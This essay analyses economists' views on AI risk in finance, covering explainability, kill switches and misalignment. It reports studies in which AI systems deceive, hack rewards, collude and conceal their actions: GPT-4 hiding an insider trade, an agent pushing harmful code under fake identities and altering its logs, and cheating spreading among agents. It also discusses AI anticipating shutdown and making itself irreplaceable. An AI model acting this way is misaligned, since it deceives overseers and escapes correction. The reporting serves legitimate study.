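Danielsson has changed his position, or at least his emphasis, on whether AI must explain its decisions. In 2024, he and Uthemann called it "essential that AI can explain its reasoning", as people have to, and said that AI that could not was suitable only for some uses. In his 2025 column, Danielsson wrote that authorities should not persist in demanding explainable models, which he thought was a demand from before AI. That December he called black-box AI inevitable. He argued that forcing firms to open their models would make them less competitive and easier to attack, so supervisors should put their effort elsewhere, including into tracking which models firms use, where they run, what they do and when they change.

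These positions are compatible if explanations are essential for AI that advises governments on policy but optional for a bank's trading program. Danielsson doesn't draw that line clearly, though, and giving up on explanations makes the accountability problem he describes worse. He and Uthemann complain that banks cannot explain their AI and that investigators find little evidence afterwards, and a supervisor that stopped asking for explanations would have even less evidence.

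Other authorities still ask firms to explain their AI's decisions. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* describes a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper points out that expectations about explainability do not change when a firm buys its AI from someone else. It also cites a 2024 survey of British firms in which half said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A bank in that position might be unable to say why its program sold bonds at 2:14, but it could still run the program through thousands of simulated afternoons and report how often heavy selling set off a fall in prices.

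### Kill switches

In the 2019 draft, Daníelsson and colleagues wanted a kill switch, mainly for an AI that a government had put in charge of financial regulation. The government would need to turn the AI off if it threatened society, and be able to act without its advice.

By 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann doubted that an off switch would always work, especially for private trading systems. Exchanges can halt trading in a crash, but an AI may trade across many markets using a strategy that no person understands or can unwind. Suppose a bank's program buys bonds worth 500 million and is about to sell futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) that would cancel the risk. If someone switches it off before the sale, the bank holds the bonds unprotected, and a 3% fall in their price costs it 15 million. With hundreds of linked positions, the staff might not know which to close first.

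They had also come to doubt that the off switch suited the use intended in the 2019 draft. A regulator might depend on its AI for so many vital functions that turning it off would seem too dangerous. In December 2025 Daníelsson added that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented, and that AI might anticipate attempts to shut it down.

Most of these are reasons to prepare for a shutdown rather than give up on one. A bank could rehearse closing its program's positions and keep enough trained people to take over. Danielsson warns that automation may eliminate many junior risk and operations jobs. If it does, after some years there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work.

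### When the regulator's AI decides

Suppose a supervisory authority's AI orders a bank to hold more capital, and the bank thinks this is a mistake. If a human supervisor had made the decision, the bank could challenge it in court. The supervisor would explain their reasoning, and the authority would explain the guidelines behind it. A judge could then find that the guidelines were sound but the supervisor had misapplied them.

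Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an AI may not separate the guidelines from the decision, since they come out of the same trained network. It may also be unable to explain the legal basis for the decision. The authority could have an official review the AI's recommendation and justify the decision in their own words. That would give the judge something to examine, but only if the official had checked the recommendation and not just found reasons for it afterwards.

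Using one system for every decision also changes the effect of a mistake. Suppose 20 human supervisors each oversee five banks. If one supervisor misreads a rule, five banks suffer, and they can point to how the other 95 were treated. The authority can retrain or dismiss the supervisor. If a single AI misreads the rule, all 100 banks get the same wrong answer, which looks like consistency. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest running several systems, but then somebody has to decide what to do when their answers differ. A single system does have the advantage that one bank's successful appeal could expose the error for all 100 and let the authority correct it everywhere at once.

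The 2019 draft claimed that a government can ask a human candidate about hypothetical cases before hiring her, but cannot do the same with AI. This is wrong for current systems, which can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, and the 2024 paper recommends testing a regulator's AI on hypothetical crises. A bank appealing a decision could use the same method by asking the court to have the AI decide the case again with one fact changed, such as the nationality of the bank's owners. If the law said that nationality was irrelevant but the required capital changed, the bank would have evidence of a mistake even if the AI could not explain its decision.

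## How this compares with misalignment in AI safety research

Danielsson and Uthemann took much of their list of dangers from AI safety research. They recommend a 2019 book by Stuart Russell as an introduction to AI, and they cite papers led by Laura Weidinger, Yoshua Bengio and Toby Shevlane on malicious use, misinformation and loss of human control. The danger they call misalignment seems to be their version of loss of control. They added the market power of a few AI vendors to the list.

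Danielsson and Uthemann use "misalignment" in a wider sense than is usual in AI safety research. Safety researchers mostly ask whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Danielsson and Uthemann also ask whether it does what the financial authorities want, although the authorities did not build it or give it instructions.

### Three failures under one word

If a bank tells its AI to make as much profit as it can within the law, the AI could still do harm in at least three ways. Danielsson's "misalignment" covers all of them, though he doesn't divide them this way.

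| What the AI does | Does it follow the bank's instructions? | Would closer obedience help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells pensioners a legal but terrible product | Yes | No |
| Trades on an illegal tip | No | Yes |
| Sells as prices fall, while 20 other banks' AIs do the same | Yes | No |

Safety researchers usually reserve the word "misalignment" for cases like trading on the illegal tip. An economist has good reason to care about all three cases, but they need different remedies. If developers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, the illegal trades would stop, but sales of the terrible product would probably increase.

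In their 2024 paper on crises, Danielsson and Uthemann switch between these meanings within a paragraph. They start with the difficulty of aligning an AI's incentives with its owner's, then turn to the "misalignment problem between individually rational behaviour and socially desirable outcomes". A perfectly obedient AI would solve the first problem but not the second.

Brunnermeier explains that safety researchers also distinguish two ways an AI can depart from its designer's wishes. In outer misalignment, the designer writes down the wrong goal. In inner misalignment, the goal is fine, but training produces a system that pursues something else. His example of inner misalignment is a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so holding them earned good returns throughout training, and the system may have learned just to hold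 them. If so, it will keep holding them when rates rise, and lose money.

Danielsson's f(x) formula describes outer misalignment, since the machine minimises the function it is given, but that function leaves something out. He says much less about inner misalignment, although it could easily arise in finance. Calm periods last for years, and a program trained on them can learn behaviour that looks sound until conditions change.

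### The insider-trading experiment

Danielsson's usual example of an AI defying its instructions comes from an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, first published in 2023. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. They pressured it to perform and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and later hid this from its fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

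Danielsson has given differing accounts of GPT-4's instructions in the experiment. In 2024, he and Uthemann wrote that the researchers had told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable. In their May 2025 brief, Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that it had instructions to comply with securities laws and maximise profits, which makes the experiment a test of two conflicting goals. He repeated the later version in his August 2026 slides. He also classified the experiment as misalignment in 2024 but as malicious use in 2025.

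Both summaries suggest that GPT-4 was given a single set of instructions, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a range, from permissive or profit-oriented to strongly discouraging. Changing the instructions substantially changed how likely GPT-4 was to make the trade. Their wording evidently restrained it to some extent, even if Danielsson is right to conclude from the experiment that fines, jail and lost bonuses do not restrain an AI.

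Shkolnikov also doubts that the experiment shows the model forming an intention to deceive on its own, because the researchers supplied the role and the objective. He compares the model with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade on the tip and deny it, even though it has no intention to deceive.

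Shkolnikov tells the difference by comparing false denials from a model that traded with false confessions from a model that did not. Only the denial protects any gains, so a model that favours false denials over false confessions is probably responding to the advantage of lying. The September 2025 paper for the Systemic Risk Centre says that the model lied about its trading "when profitable", which assumes that it was responding to that advantage. Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models gave mixed results. Some apparent deception was not a response to the advantage of lying, but in other tests the model's preference for deceiving did depend on what the recipient knew.

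Much of this matters little to a regulator, because a bank would also give its AI a role and a profit goal, and the trade would be illegal whatever caused it. The cause matters more to the bank, which can change the role and the pressure if they led to the trade.

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how often current models would break the rules. A better test would distinguish an AI that breaks a rule because it was ordered to get a result from one that does so just to hit a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does this for 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions. One version orders the agent to reach the outcome, and the other only gives it an ideal figure to aim for. A bank's AI would often be in the second position, with a sales target and no instruction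 to cheat.

Danielsson's newer example, the OpenAI hacking test of July 2026, also involves AI pursuing a narrow goal in a harmful way that nobody intended. Brunnermeier adds a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents had internet access and the providers' cyber safeguards were switched off. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, used fake identities to push the person in charge to accept it, and altered the record of its actions to seem innocent. So newer models can also conceal what they do, though neither test involved a financial task.

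### Programs that learn to collude

Danielsson and Uthemann's main example of programs doing harm together is an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). The pricing programs in it learned by trial and error and settled on collusive prices, though nobody had told them to collude.

An invented example shows how this can happen without an agreement. Two sellers each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. A seller that cuts its price alone earns 13 that day, but its rival then matches the cut and both earn 6 a day from then on. Over three days, a seller earns 25 by cutting its price and 30 by keeping it high. A program that remembers yesterday's prices can learn that the high price earns more by trying both options.

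When pricing programs collude, their owners have no reason to complain, because they make more money at their customers' expense. This resembles the pensioners' case, except that collusion takes at least two sellers. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will collude more easily than people do, partly because it knows the law only if someone teaches it. That is true of a simple pricing program, but a modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about price-fixing.

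Brunnermeier worries about schemes in financial markets to push up a price and then sell to latecomers. He cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) on trading programs that collude in ways people cannot explain. If many programs each buy a little, none buys enough for a regulator to identify it as the manipulator. But he also cites Anand and colleagues (2025), who found that simple trial-and-error programs coordinate better than language models, which behave in more varied and unpredictable ways. So results like Calvano's may not apply to the language models that banks are now adopting.

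Brunnermeier suggests two remedies that do not depend on what the programs intend. One is to hold firms liable for collusive outcomes. The other is to group trades into frequent auctions at random times, which would make it harder for colluding programs to detect and punish a defector.

### One day in a thousand

Collusion at least benefits the firms involved. In a financial crisis almost everyone can lose, including the firms whose programs sold.

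Danielsson attributes this to the bank's switch from seeking profit to trying to survive, which he calls the "one day out of a thousand" problem. He starts from a rule the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, which he states as maximising profits subject to not going bankrupt. The constraint hardly matters until bankruptcy becomes a real possibility. A thousand trading days is about four years, so a program's training data might not include a day when survival came first if it covered only three years.

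Strictly speaking, the bank has the same goal on ordinary days and in a crisis, and a program that sells everything to save the bank is doing what the bank wants. Danielsson reduces the bank's choice to running, which means selling its assets, or staying. If it runs and no crisis follows, it has sold good assets cheaply for no benefit. If a crisis does follow, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

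AI can make this better or worse. If the programs classify a shock as minor, they buy what others are selling and steady the market faster than people could. If they predict a crisis, each tries to sell before the others, and Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. In 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that today an AI might sell everything before its owner could answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve. If the owner would have agreed to wait, the AI has failed its owner as well as society.

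Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested something close to this in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all played by the same language model. Over 12 rounds, the depositors chose whether to withdraw. Each saw its own position and the previous round's public figures, but could not talk to the others. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, and nobody told them to cause trouble. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the models it failed every time. In a similar game where lenders chose whether to renew a company's debts, 83% of runs ended in failure.

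These figures do not predict how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which both survival and failure were possible. They also asked each depositor for a probability of withdrawing and let the simulator draw the action. A depositor that answered 10% every round would have only a 28% chance of never withdrawing in 12 rounds, so even slightly cautious depositors could cause a run. Each simulation used copies of one model, so the results cannot show how much the depositors' similarity contributed to the failures, which is the question most relevant to Danielsson's work.

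When they let depositors form a coalition whose members committed their money, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals set off more withdrawals. This remedy didn't require changing what the depositors wanted. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal for automatic central bank lending relies on the same idea, because a program has less incentive to sell first if it predicts that help will arrive.

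### Cheating that spreads

Being in a group can also lead AI agents to break their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an honest agent had to accept a failure or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

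The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating on the first problem from 30% to 12%.

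A bank could create similar conditions without meaning to. Suppose several AI agents prepare its risk reports and share a folder of past work. One agent finds a misleading way to pass an automated check, and the folder records the report as accepted. The other agents can now copy the method, and the record suggests that it is allowed. Even if the bank later caught the report, it might also have to remove it from the folder. The risk is smaller between banks, because competitors do not normally show each other their work. Danielsson suggests that their programs could still learn from one another through market prices, but they would learn much less from a price than from a file of code.

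Vaid studied only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For a bank worried about cheating spreading this way, the choice of model may matter more than any rule about sharing files.

### Rewards and training

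Danielsson writes in his slides that "We don't know how to incentivise AI," which is how an economist would put the problem. A regulator usually accepts that bankers want money and arranges fines and bonuses so that they earn more by behaving well. Safety researchers instead try to use training to change what the AI pursues. Danielsson and Uthemann come close to this approach when they observe that people learn ethics before a bank hires them and suggest that AI might need a similar broad education.

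Training has its own incentive problem, because a model may learn to seek high scores from whatever grades its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Jérémy Scheurer also led the insider-trading experiment.

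They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both conditions, the late version mostly did what the grader rewarded, even though the leadership wanted the opposite.

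Danielsson's claim that "Carrots and sticks do not work on AI" is too strong, because the late version responded sharply to what it believed earned a reward. But a fine on a bank would affect its AI only if somebody retrained the AI or changed its instructions. The reward also has to go to the right behaviour. A bank that trained its AI against automated compliance software might get a system that aimed to pass the software's checks whether or not it complied with the law.

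Højmark and colleagues found the upward trend on some coding and alignment tasks, in versions that OpenAI had not given its safety training. A finished product may behave better. But even if training worked perfectly, it would give the AI the goals its developer or the bank had chosen. That training could stop the illegal trade, but it would not protect the pensioners unless somebody also trained the AI to care about them.

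### Whether anyone could tell

Brunnermeier's argument that misalignment may become undetectable rests on what he calls "asymmetric understanding", in which the AI understands people better than they understand it. A bank usually knows things about its loans that a supervisor does not, but it could explain them, whereas a supervisor could have all the data behind an AI's decision and still not understand it. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first took it for a mistake and only later saw why it was strong.

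Højmark and colleagues give some reason to doubt that misalignment would stay hidden. They changed one of o3's beliefs and watched what happened, which did not require understanding how o3 reached its decisions. A supervisor could try the same with a bank's AI, training one copy to believe that the authorities check a certain report and another to believe that they don't. If only the first copy reported honestly, the supervisor would have evidence that the AI's honesty depends on whether it expects to be checked.

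But this requires access to the model and the ability to retrain it, and a supervisor would probably need the developer's help for that. Some models also recognise such tests. Højmark and colleagues describe cases in which a model sided with users because it inferred that the graders wanted it to. Brunnermeier's "undetectable" is too strong for current systems, but detection may get harder as models get better at recognising tests.

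Brunnermeier proposes leaving the AI's goal deliberately incomplete. The AI would treat its instructions as evidence of what people want, and would have a reason to defer to those people when unsure. In terms of Danielsson's formula, it would allow for a missing z and ask before pushing f(x) lower. Brunnermeier wants it to learn the preferences of the regulator and the central bank. That would help with all three failures, but a bank has little reason to buy an AI that sides with the regulator. The authorities would have to require it.

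### Seeking power

Many safety researchers worry that an AI could seek influence or resist being changed, because either would help it achieve almost any goal. Højmark and colleagues mention the possibility that a model pleases its grader to avoid modification or gain influence later. Danielsson says very little about this broader worry, although loss of human control was on the list that he and Uthemann borrowed.

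The main exception is a remark in World Commerce Review's *Taking advantage of AI* that an AI working for the authorities "could optimise to become irreplaceable". Even an AI with no such aim could do its work so cheaply and well that officials came to depend on it too much to switch it off. The difference would matter if an authority tried to reduce its dependence, because a merely useful AI would help to train its replacement, while one that was optimising to stay would have a reason to train it badly.
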